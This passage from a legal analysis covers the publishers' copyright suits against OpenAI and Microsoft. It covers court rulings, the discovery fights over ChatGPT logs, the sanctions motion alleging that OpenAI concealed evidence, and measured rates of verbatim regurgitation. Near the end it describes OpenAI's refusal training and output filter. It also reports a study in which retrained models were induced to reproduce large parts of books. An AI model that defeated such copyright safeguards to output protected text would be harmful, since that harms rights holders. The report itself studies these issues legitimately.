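The publishers also claimed contributory infringement, in case the court found that users, rather than the companies, did the copying. For these claims, they had to allege that users had infringed and that the companies knew about it.

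The companies said there was no sign of an infringing user. They relied on a 1998 case in which the legal publisher West accused a rival, Matthew Bender, of contributing to infringement by selling CD-ROMs of court opinions. Buyers could have used the discs to recreate West's printed volumes, but West could show only that its own lawyer had done so, and West lost. The comparison has some force because The Times created its examples for the lawsuit. Judge Stein distinguished the case because West had lost at summary judgment, after the evidence was in. He found the publishers' long exhibits and their allegation of "widely publicized" copying by users enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

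The dispute over knowledge depended partly on where the cases were heard. The Second Circuit requires only that a defendant had reason to know of the infringement, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires actual knowledge of specific acts or deliberate blindness to them. Judge Stein applied the Second Circuit standard, citing press reports of users extracting copyrighted text and The Times's warning that the companies' tools infringed its work. If the panel had sent the cases to California, OpenAI might have had a better chance on this point.

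The companies' other defense relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision for Sony in the Betamax case. Judge Stein thought the decision did not rule out liability for materially contributing to infringement. He also thought the facts differed. Sony had no further contact with its customers after selling them a recorder, whereas a chatbot company answers every prompt. Sony also had not built its recorder from other people's films. He found a closer comparison in a 1911 case about an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur*, in which the producer was liable for others' showings because it had supplied the work itself.

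His reading lasted less than a year, until the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision of March 2026 eliminated the material contribution theory.

### Unfair competition

The publishers hoped to use New York's unfair competition law to protect the value of their reporting beyond its wording. But section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, a state law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one in the Act, such as the right to control copying.

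The Second Circuit allows a narrow exception for "hot news", which comes from a 1918 Supreme Court case between the Associated Press and a rival agency. A publisher must show that its information is time-sensitive, that the defendant is free-riding on its work, and that this threatens the existence of its product. In 2011 the court applied the exception strictly in a suit by financial firms against Theflyonthewall.com, a website that reported their stock recommendations. The court found no free-riding because the site named the firm behind each recommendation and so was not selling the news as its own.

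The chatbots' answers had also given credit. In most of the publishers' examples, the user asked for an article by its title, and the answer usually repeated that title. The prompts in the two groups' exhibits of memorized text instead quoted the articles, so whoever wrote those prompts already had part of the text. The publishers also did not allege that those articles were fresh news when ChatGPT reproduced them.

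The claim over Wirecutter's recommendations failed for similar reasons. Its reviews come from long testing and are not breaking news. At the hearing, The Times's lawyers argued that guides to Black Friday sales and Christmas presents are time-sensitive. But the complaint was about losing sales commissions, which can happen at any time of year. The chatbots had also named Wirecutter as their source, and Judge Stein thought the recommendations would have had little value without its name.

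He accepted that the companies may well misappropriate Wirecutter's work, harm The Times and save themselves the cost of testing products, but he considered that a matter for copyright law. This leaves bare lists of recommended products almost unprotected. The emphasis on credit also suits chatbots poorly, since naming Wirecutter in an answer does not bring the reader to its site. The publishers might have done better by citing answers that reported fresh news without naming a source, but the dismissal was permanent.

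### Trademarks

The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News and The Denver Post, four of the eight Alden papers, brought the trademark claims. They accused the companies of damaging the papers' names by attaching them to inaccurate text that the papers had not published.

Federal law protects a mark from this kind of harm only if it is widely recognized by the general public across the United States. OpenAI argued that the papers had not alleged enough to show that their marks were this famous. Judge Stein disagreed, citing their allegations that they had published for more than a century, circulated in all 50 states and won 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. The four papers would still have had to prove their fame, which might have been difficult for The Mercury News outside California.

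Microsoft challenged the New York claim as unconstitutional, arguing that the state was trying to regulate business elsewhere. The judge answered that the statute covers marks on goods sold or transported in New York and does not favor local companies. The Supreme Court had also held in 2023 that an effect on business in other states does not by itself invalidate a state law.

### Summaries of news articles

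CIR's claim about abridgments bears on far more chatbot answers than word-for-word copying does. Copying infringes only if the result is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. The usual test is whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. When a work mixes facts with original expression, as news does, the court compares only the expression.

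CIR had submitted summaries of its articles from ChatGPT and Copilot. Judge Stein compared them with the articles himself, which a judge may do when the only similarity lies in material that copyright does not protect. The summaries presented the articles' facts in bullet points or short paragraphs, with a different arrangement, sentence structure, tone and length. He held that they did not infringe and permanently dismissed this part of the case.

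The holding covers only the summaries in CIR's exhibit, so an answer that followed an article sentence by sentence and changed a few words could still infringe. The decision is still a serious loss for the publishers. Many readers who learn the findings of a Mother Jones investigation from five bullet points may never open the article, and under this ruling CIR cannot sue over those bullet points as copies. The reasoning helps OpenAI less against the authors, because a novelist invents the plot and characters, and a detailed summary of a novel may therefore repeat protected expression.

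### Ziff Davis and the newer models

Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, but not Microsoft, in April 2025, three weeks after the panel's order. Its more than 45 online brands, including the technology sites CNET and PCMag, the gaming site IGN and the news site Mashable, publish nearly two million articles a year. It mostly does not use paywalls and earns its income largely from advertising, licensing and commissions on products that readers buy through its reviews, so it depends on people visiting its pages.

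Ziff Davis's suit joined the multidistrict litigation. Its amended complaint had nine claims, and OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss six. In his *Opinion & Order* (2025) of December 15, he let the claims for contributory infringement and removal of copyright management information (CMI) continue, for the reasons he had given in April. He also allowed a claim for distributing articles without their CMI, which the other publishers had lost. He dismissed a claim that OpenAI had bypassed Ziff Davis's robots.txt files.

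The opinion also rejected another state-law claim, unjust enrichment, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that the defendant ought not to keep. Ziff Davis argued that its claim against OpenAI differed from a copyright claim because it concerned the use of articles to develop new technology, not just their reproduction. Judge Stein held that the claim still concerned the unauthorized use of copyrighted work, which copyright law governs, so the Copyright Act preempted it. After the two opinions, publishers who want payment for the training itself have to rely mainly on federal copyright law.

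On trademarks, he was stricter than in April. Ziff Davis said that seven of its marks were famous, but only the claim for Mashable survived, because Ziff Davis had stated in its complaint that Mashable earned its reputation under the MASHABLE mark and had made no such link for the other six. The result had little to do with how many people knew each name, since at least one of those six had almost 24 million visitors a month, compared with about 13 million for Mashable.

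The most far-reaching part of the ruling put on hold Ziff Davis's claims about nine of OpenAI's newer models: o1, o1 mini, o1-pro, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI had asked for the pause. The judge agreed because investigating these models would have required more witnesses and documents, and he did not want to delay a decision on the main copyright questions.

This keeps the litigation manageable, but the first fair use ruling will concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The reasoning should also apply to newer models that OpenAI trained in a similar way. If the company changed its data sources or its safeguards against regurgitation, the parties may have to argue parts of the case again.

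OpenAI later tried to pause the whole Ziff Davis suit, complaining that the publisher had fallen behind in discovery, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. Ziff Davis was still among the news plaintiffs at summary judgment.

### The suits filed since November 2025

On November 26, 2025, nine newspapers that MediaNews Group owns or manages sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They are the San Bernardino Sun, the Los Angeles Daily News and The San Diego Union-Tribune in California; The Virginian-Pilot and the Daily Press in Virginia; and the Boston Herald, the Boulder Daily Camera, the Hartford Courant and Pennsylvania's The Morning Call. They sought more than $10 billion and had the same lawyer as the eight papers that sued in 2024, according to Maio's *9 more newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft*. U.S. News & World Report, which publishes rankings of universities and hospitals, filed a separate suit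 the same day. The court combined both suits with the existing cases within days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

In an *Order* (2025) of December 11, Judge Stein told the nine papers to explain why their suit should not wait until he had decided summary judgment in the Times, Daily News, CIR and Intercept cases. U.S. News received a similar order. Both suits are in the MDL, but neither is part of the news plaintiffs' summary judgment motions.

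Three publishers outside the news business also sued OpenAI in March 2026: Encyclopaedia Britannica, its subsidiary Merriam-Webster, and Gracenote, which supplies entertainment data. They and OpenAI agreed to pause the cases, and Judge Stein approved the pause on April 21, as reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026).

The largest group of newspapers to sue OpenAI and Microsoft filed its suit on June 24, 2026. Richner Communications, a Long Island publisher, led the coalition, whose members own nearly 400 local and regional papers. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, had been New Jersey's attorney general until earlier that year. Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* quotes their warning that the AI boom would be a "death knell for local journalism". They allege that the companies copied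 articles from behind paywalls and removed the copyright management information. Five days after they sued, the judge asked them, too, why their suit should not wait, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026).

More publishers sued over the following months. The instructional website wikiHow sued OpenAI in August, and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued both companies on September 4. Microsoft said the suit surprised it and that it was always happy to "sit down and explore solutions" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*). OpenAI repeated that it trains on publicly available data and relies on fair use.

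USA Today sued OpenAI after summary judgment briefing had begun, making the same three claims The Times still had against the company. Two newspaper groups, Emmerich Newspapers and Boone Newsmedia, sued in federal court in Mississippi. By late November 2026, the panel had conditionally transferred Emmerich's case to Judge Stein, while Boone's was still in Mississippi, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

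Publishers abroad have mostly gone to court in their own countries, and those courts' decisions do not bind Judge Stein. The trade publication Press Gazette lists suits against OpenAI by a coalition of Canadian news organizations, the Brazilian newspaper Folha and a body representing Danish publishers. Several Indian publishers have asked to join a case that the news agency ANI brought in New Delhi.

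The three-year deadline may explain when some of the U.S. suits were filed. The suits of November 26, 2025 came days before the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Judge Stein mentioned that release when he rejected OpenAI's argument against The Times. A newspaper that sued in the summer of 2026 will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect copying until 2023, because millions of people were using ChatGPT by then. If it learned of the copying only from The Times's lawsuit, its three years end on December 27, 2026.

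## The fight over ChatGPT logs and OpenAI's evidence

### Why the publishers wanted users' conversations

Exhibit J showed that GPT-4 could reproduce Times articles, but the newspaper's team had written the prompts. To find out how often ordinary users received such text, the publishers needed OpenAI's output logs, which record users' prompts and ChatGPT's responses.

The logs matter to several claims. An answer that repeats an article is a separate act of alleged infringement, and an answer based on freshly fetched text is evidence of live retrieval. The logs also bear on fair use because they can show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for reading the news.

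In May 2024 the publishers asked for all logs related to their content, and OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them. OpenAI (2025) explained to Judge Stein that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only details such as the date remain searchable. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned The New York Times. The court and the publishers spent much of the next two years working around this limitation, which the publishers now say OpenAI misrepresented.

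### The order to preserve output logs

A company facing a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting records that may be relevant. OpenAI kept most ChatGPT conversations but continued to delete those that users had erased or held in "Temporary Chat" mode. On January 13, 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Wang to stop the deletions. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and out of proportion to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025).

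On May 13, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. OpenAI asked her to reconsider on May 15, and she refused on May 16. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025) records one of OpenAI's main arguments, which was that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the comparatively few it had destroyed could not add much. That would be true if the deleted conversations resembled the rest, but people who have used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. If so, even a huge archive of undeleted chats would understate how often people use ChatGPT this way.

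The order also affected people outside the lawsuit. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, tried to join the case to oppose the preservation of all ChatGPT output, Law360 reported. In June OpenAI took its objections to Judge Stein, who rejected them. Stein suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

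OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already set aside. The fight over deleted chats added little to the main body of evidence. The sample OpenAI later handed over excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' ChatGPT Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

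OpenAI said it could not search the whole archive, so the two sides agreed to search a sample, but they disagreed about its size. On May 20, 2025, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but eventually agreed to start with OpenAI's figure while reserving the right to ask for more.

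The publishers wanted a large sample because they estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to involve their content. At that rate, 20 million conversations would include 200 to 1,200 examples, and 120 million would include 1,200 to 7,200. Two hundred examples are enough for a fair estimate of the overall rate, but over two years they average about eight a month, which is too few to show how the rate changed or how it differed between newspapers.

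The National Law Review puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, though it would be an even smaller share of the "tens of billions" that the same article says OpenAI preserved. The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on how many conversations it contains, and hardly at all on their share of the archive. But if some kinds of conversation are more likely than others to be missing, the sample will be biased however large it is.

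In August 2025 the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of dates and other details that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then began retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying them. De-identification software removes or masks names, addresses and other details that could reveal who wrote the text. The process is imperfect, because someone who describes an unusual illness, a job and a small town may be recognizable without a name. The software can also remove too much, as the publishers soon discovered.

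### The order to hand over the sample

On October 14, 2025, the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing all 20 million conversations. OpenAI refused and proposed to run search terms over the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers went to court the next day and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. OpenAI replied that the two sides had agreed only on how to build the sample and had never discussed which parts of it the publishers would receive.

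Magistrate Judge Wang sided with the publishers on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). She said OpenAI had not explained why the existing safeguards were inadequate to protect its users. She also cited a California case in which music publishers suing Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, obtained a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the California court never had to weigh the privacy of the people in it.

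OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to Judge Stein before she answered. In a November 14 letter, OpenAI (2025) told Wang that de-identifying 20 million records would take until the end of the month, so it could not hand over the data that day, as the publishers demanded. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the concern for privacy a "pretext" for withholding evidence.

In early December, Wang refused to change her order. She found it hard to understand why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying the entire sample if it had never meant to hand over more than a tiny part. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some undisclosed reason, and that neither explanation "bode well for OpenAI."

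### Privacy and relevance

OpenAI's best argument was that, by the publishers' own estimate, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their articles. People use ChatGPT to draft letters to their partners, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and nobody had asked the people in the sample for consent. The publishers had originally requested only logs related to their content, and OpenAI said Wang had ordered far more without considering whether it was proportionate, as federal rules require. Other plaintiffs soon demanded access to the same 20 million conversations. In its updated brief of December 10, OpenAI (2025) urged Judge Stein to step in immediately.

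OpenAI relied on a 2010 decision by the Second Circuit, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sought wiretap recordings of thousands of conversations, many involving innocent people, and the appeals court faulted an order requiring their disclosure without first limiting it to the relevant conversations.

On January 5, 2026, Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders. He found *Rajaratnam* a poor comparison because it depended on whether the wiretaps were legal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the ordinary course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he relied on three protections: the limit of 20 million conversations, the de-identification,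 and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

A judge may overturn a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have made the same order. His distinction from wiretapping is legally sound but less reassuring to users, because a person who types a medical question into ChatGPT has chosen to share it with OpenAI but not with a newspaper's lawyers.

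The publishers had the better argument on relevance, because the unrelated conversations are needed to calculate a rate. If OpenAI had handed over only the matches, nobody outside the company could have checked how many it had missed or what share of all use they represented. A search for newspapers' names would also miss an answer that repeated an article without naming its source. OpenAI itself later relied on the full sample. In an October 2026 brief, described in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it cited a count of 24 verbatim outputs, which is meaningful only in comparison with the other conversations.

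A stricter arrangement, in which a neutral expert searched the whole sample and gave each side the matches and totals, might have satisfied both sides. But by late 2025 the publishers no longer trusted OpenAI's account of its own data, and the discovery deadline was close.

### The redactions and the larger productions of 2026

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after applying more than 19 billion redactions with an AI tool. At a hearing a month later, Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log across 15.4 million logs. She called the redactions "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI had added extra layers of redaction to its usual tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". It supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, five weeks before fact discovery closed. The publishers say this version still hid some of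 their own names and web domains, which are obvious search terms.

By then they had also asked the court to make Microsoft hand over Copilot logs in searchable form, according to Ars Technica. Microsoft declined to comment to the site.

In late January the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee chosen to testify for the company, about its investigations of copied text. They learned of two more collections of ChatGPT conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Three days later they asked the court to order OpenAI to produce the larger collection. OpenAI objected that producing it would be a "massively burdensome process" and that the data was incomplete and useless to the case. It said the conversations came from the same pool as the sample.

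Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million logs on March 9, 2026. She also gave the publishers and authors access to parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from regurgitating protected books and articles. The earlier logs are valuable to the publishers because a filter can stop an answer from reaching the user without removing the memorized text from the model, so later logs may understate how much the models memorized. However, these logs contain no live retrieval, so they cannot show how often ChatGPT copied articles it had just fetched.

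In May, the publishers asked OpenAI about a dataset they had come across. OpenAI told them that it was the 78 million conversations, and that they had been able to inspect it since April 2025 on the computer set up for examining training data. The publishers replied that this made no sense, since OpenAI had spent months opposing the release of those conversations on privacy grounds.

### What the publishers say OpenAI concealed

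On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They mainly accuse OpenAI of repeatedly claiming it could not search its training data and logs for their work when it had already done so.

The first disputed statement came at a hearing in September 2024, when OpenAI's lawyer said the company did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". Wang therefore approved a "sandbox", a closely controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The experts and lawyers flew across the country to use it. They reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and in November OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI says The Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this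 change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive that the newspaper should not have been using for storage. It also says that no data was lost and that The Times only had to run its searches again.

The publishers allege that during this time OpenAI already had tools for finding their articles. The tools came from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to detect and block regurgitation that originated in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its staff searched training datasets for the publishers' content and kept the Times articles that the models were most likely to repeat. They also collected ChatGPT conversations and by June 2023 had 78 million with personal details removed. The publishers first saw the name "Giraffe" in a list of search terms that OpenAI sent them in June 2024, and did not learn what the project had done until much later.

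The second set of statements is about the output logs. In March 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had no tool that could search for the publishers' "intellectual property". In May, Monaco declared under oath that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and that building one would be very costly. In August he declared that 20 million records was "far larger than any dataset I have previously scrubbed" with OpenAI's de-identification tool.

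The publishers say Monaco contradicted these statements when they questioned him again on April 8, 2026, nearly six weeks after fact discovery had ended. Wang had ordered the second session because Monaco was poorly prepared for the first and OpenAI's lawyers had improperly obstructed the questioning. The publishers also point out that soon after The Times sued, OpenAI searched for the examples in Exhibit J in the logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

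The public version of the brief blacks out most of Monaco's answers, so it is hard to judge how direct the contradiction was. Some of the earlier statements may be literally true. Searching a prepared collection of 78 million conversations is easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage, and OpenAI could say that Monaco had never used that tool on so many records. But the publishers were asking for this kind of material, and Wang was deciding how to obtain it based on what OpenAI had told her. An accurate statement about the archive would still have misled her if OpenAI left out that it had a large, searchable collection ready. OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that Project Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers', but conceded that the two were closely related.

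### The missing conversations

The sanctions motion also covers lost evidence. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes an earlier letter in which the publishers complained about this and asked Wang to hold the company in contempt. The publishers say OpenAI compressed logs at least 24 times after December 2023, making tens of billions of them unsearchable. They say it also destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.

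OpenAI can decompress compressed logs, as it did for the sample of 20 million, though this takes resources. It cannot recover deleted conversations. The publishers treat compression and deletion together because they believe OpenAI could have searched each month's logs for their articles before doing either.

The preservation order of May 2025 makes the later deletions more serious. The publishers say that OpenAI considered how to comply, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. They also say that more than a million of the conversations they had picked, or 5% of the sample, were lost to continuing deletions before OpenAI could produce them. OpenAI replaced these with others, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say 10% of the sample was replaced, though their figures add up to closer to 9%. They argue that the replacements left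 the sample with too few conversations involving live retrieval.

If the replacements were a random mix, they would have little effect on an estimate of how often ChatGPT repeats articles. But the publishers' expert says that conversations with live retrieval were more likely to disappear. In that case, the sample would be least reliable on live retrieval, where the publishers have the fewest alternatives. The only other logs that include any live retrieval are a set that OpenAI produced on May 28, 2026.

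### The penalties and OpenAI's reply

The publishers want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample for any purpose;
- find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles through live retrieval;
- forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
- tell the jury that these findings bind it;
- make OpenAI pay the legal and expert fees that its conduct caused.

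They want to go on using the sample themselves, though only to show how OpenAI's products work and use their articles.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37 lets a court punish a party that disobeys a discovery order, including by treating disputed facts as proven. The rule is narrower for lost electronic records, where a court that finds prejudice may order only what is needed to cure it. But if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court may tell the jury to assume that the records would have hurt that party. The publishers say OpenAI's false statements prove such an intent. They have to show that the loss damaged their case, but they do not have to produce a "smoking gun" from the deleted logs, which would be impossible.

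The fees are the easiest of these requests to justify, because Wang has already found that OpenAI obstructed a deposition and that its first production was unusable. Excluding the sample would also fit the alleged wrong fairly closely. The proposed finding of systematic regurgitation goes much further. It would decide a central factual question without a trial and prevent OpenAI from arguing that regurgitation is rare, even though millions of logs survive for experts to examine.

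Crosby, the lead lawyer for The Times, accused OpenAI of lying to the publishers, the court and the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told The Inquirer that a sanctions motion was unusual and "makes the judge get down in the mud".

OpenAI responded in mid-August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case". It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also argued that the publishers had misdescribed events and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI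 Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The size of the production is at best a partial answer, because a company can hand over a great deal of data and still withhold the most important part.

Microsoft also filed a response, although the publishers had not accused it of destroying evidence. MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026) quotes Microsoft's concern that penalizing OpenAI would harm its own defense. The concern is reasonable because the Times claims that Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's infringement. A jury told to accept that ChatGPT systematically copied articles might find it hard to set that aside when judging Microsoft.

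### The effect on summary judgment

The sanctions motion was apparently still undecided in early December 2026, and it has complicated the rest of the case. The publishers sought summary judgment on only some of their claims. They appear to have held back their claims against OpenAI about output and live retrieval until the court rules on sanctions, because a ruling in their favor could establish facts they would otherwise have to prove.

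Briefing on OpenAI's summary judgment motion continued before the court decided whether to exclude the sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. In their opposition of October 23, the publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor live retrieval was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). In its brief of the same day, OpenAI used the sample as evidence that verbatim copying is rare, which is the use the publishers want the court to prohibit. If Judge Stein relied on the sample and the court later excluded it, part of his reasoning would lose its support. He could avoid this problem by deciding whether training was fair use without relying on how often ChatGPT repeats articles. The publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US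 government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### The Times's own use of AI

To support its fair use defense, OpenAI has also sought evidence about how The Times uses AI. In November 2024 Wang refused to make the newspaper hand over material about its use of other companies' AI tools, its own AI products and its views on the technology, because the case was about the defendants' copying. The newspaper's use of OpenAI's models remained in dispute. OpenAI says The Times secretly deleted evidence of that use and that nobody disputed this in court. The Times also claimed reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work, over logs from an AI tool called ChatExplorer. OpenAI cited this claim in its November 2025 objection as an example of how sensitive such conversations can be.

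## How often ChatGPT reproduces news articles

Experts for OpenAI and the publishers have searched more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations for copied news articles. They have also sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million test prompts to draw out memorized text. Both sides found very little word-for-word copying in real conversations. The test prompts produced more copying, but still from a small share of the articles.

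The tests measure what a model can reproduce when someone tries hard to make it, and only searches of the logs can measure how often ordinary users received copied text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model stores a text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the text in its output. Some memorized text is hard to extract, so a failed test does not prove that an article is absent from the model.

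### Why models repeat text

In its September 2026 brief against the authors, OpenAI said regurgitation happens because a model learns patterns that recur in its training text. If thousands of pages quote the Gettysburg Address, the model learns its wording much as it learns a common phrase. It can learn a widely quoted news paragraph in the same way, because pretraining does not separate ordinary language from popular copyrighted passages. When a user supplies the beginning of such a passage, the model may continue it word for word. OpenAI called this a "highly atypical scenario".

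OpenAI uses four safeguards. It removes duplicate passages from the training data, and it adjusts the training process so that the model gives less weight to the peculiarities of any one text. It then trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material. A filter also checks answers as the model writes them. Comparing every answer with the whole training set would be impractical, so OpenAI tested which passages its models were most likely to repeat and built the filter to detect those.

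Removing duplicates and adjusting the training reduce how much text a model memorizes. Refusals and the filter only limit how much of that text ChatGPT outputs, so the rate of copying in ChatGPT is a poor measure of how much the underlying model has stored. OpenAI's work on the filter is evidence of some memorization, since the company had to identify passages that its models tended to repeat.

### Copying in real conversations

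OpenAI's expert searched for the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations that the company had to hand over. He found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012% of the conversations, according to OpenAI's brief in the news cases. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates from their own analyses.

| Expert for | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
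| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

The experts' findings could be consistent despite the lower rates, because each expert presumably looked for their own publisher's articles. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a case, so its expert must have searched a larger collection. Together, the experts' opening reports listed 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations. The 108 million figure matches the sample of 20 million plus the 88 million older logs.

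The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words, about one or two sentences. OpenAI's expert also concluded that the source of the text would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases.

The logs are the best evidence about ordinary use, and they support OpenAI. The publishers' experts had a strong incentive to look for copying but found almost none.

### How the denominator changes the rate

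The 0.00012% figure is a share of conversations, most of which contain several outputs. The 20 million conversations include 95 million outputs, so the same 24 cases are about 0.000025% of outputs, or one in 4 million.

The rate is much higher if the count leaves out conversations unrelated to news. The publishers estimated early on that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to involve their content, which is only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If all 24 cases were in that group, ChatGPT repeated article text in 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations. This range is rough because the publishers made their estimate before anyone had searched the sample. But publishers want to know how often ChatGPT copies an article when a user asks about their journalism, and this range is closer to that than the rate across all 20 million conversations.

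A tiny rate can also produce a large number of cases. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of conversations since The Times sued. Taking 10 billion as a low figure, and assuming that the sample is representative, the calculation is:

10,000,000,000 × 24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 12,000 cases

The estimate of 12,000 passages is based on a count of only 24, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 8,000 and 18,000. A copyright owner could treat each passage as a separate infringement. But the passages are only a sentence or two long and are scattered over 10 billion conversations, so no one could read much of a newspaper this way.

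### What counts as a match

Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, the units in which a model processes text, before they treat it as evidence of memorization. Cooper puts this at about 37 words. A shorter match may be a stock phrase or text copied from the user's prompt. The 43-word passage in the logs meets this standard, but the 29-word passage is too short.

Copyright law has no equivalent of the 37-word rule. A court asks whether the defendant copied original expression, which a distinctive 30-word opening sentence may contain. The rule helps establish where a passage came from, but it doesn't determine whether copying it was lawful.

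Much shorter matches can make a model appear to have memorized almost anything. Cooper wrote the note to criticize *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper reporting that specially retrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers counted any run of five matching words, such as Cooper's example, "two cups on the table". They also generated 100 texts for every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and counted a word as reproduced if it fell within a match in any of them. The paper found some genuine copying, including passages of several hundred words, but Cooper considers the method behind the 85–90% figure invalid. He published the note because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking him about the paper, which they wanted to cite in copyright suits.

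Studies can also find more copying by looking for text from any source. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) counted model output that appeared verbatim anywhere on the internet. All the models tested produced such text in response to ordinary prompts, and the rates were similar in real conversations. Explanatory writing overlapped with existing text three to ten times as much as creative writing. ChatGPT could therefore repeat fragments of web text fairly often while rarely repeating an article from The Times.

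Percentages of a work can mislead too, because books are much longer than articles. In the authors' suits, the plaintiffs' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest continuous passage he obtained was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book, but many newspaper articles are shorter than 1,899 words.

### The publishers' objections to the log counts

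The publishers argue that the logs understate the copying, and they gave most of their reasons in their July 2026 sanctions motion. According to PayAuthors, the publishers also argued in their October opposition to summary judgment that the defendants have the burden of proof on market harm. If Judge Stein agrees, gaps in the evidence could hurt OpenAI more than the publishers.

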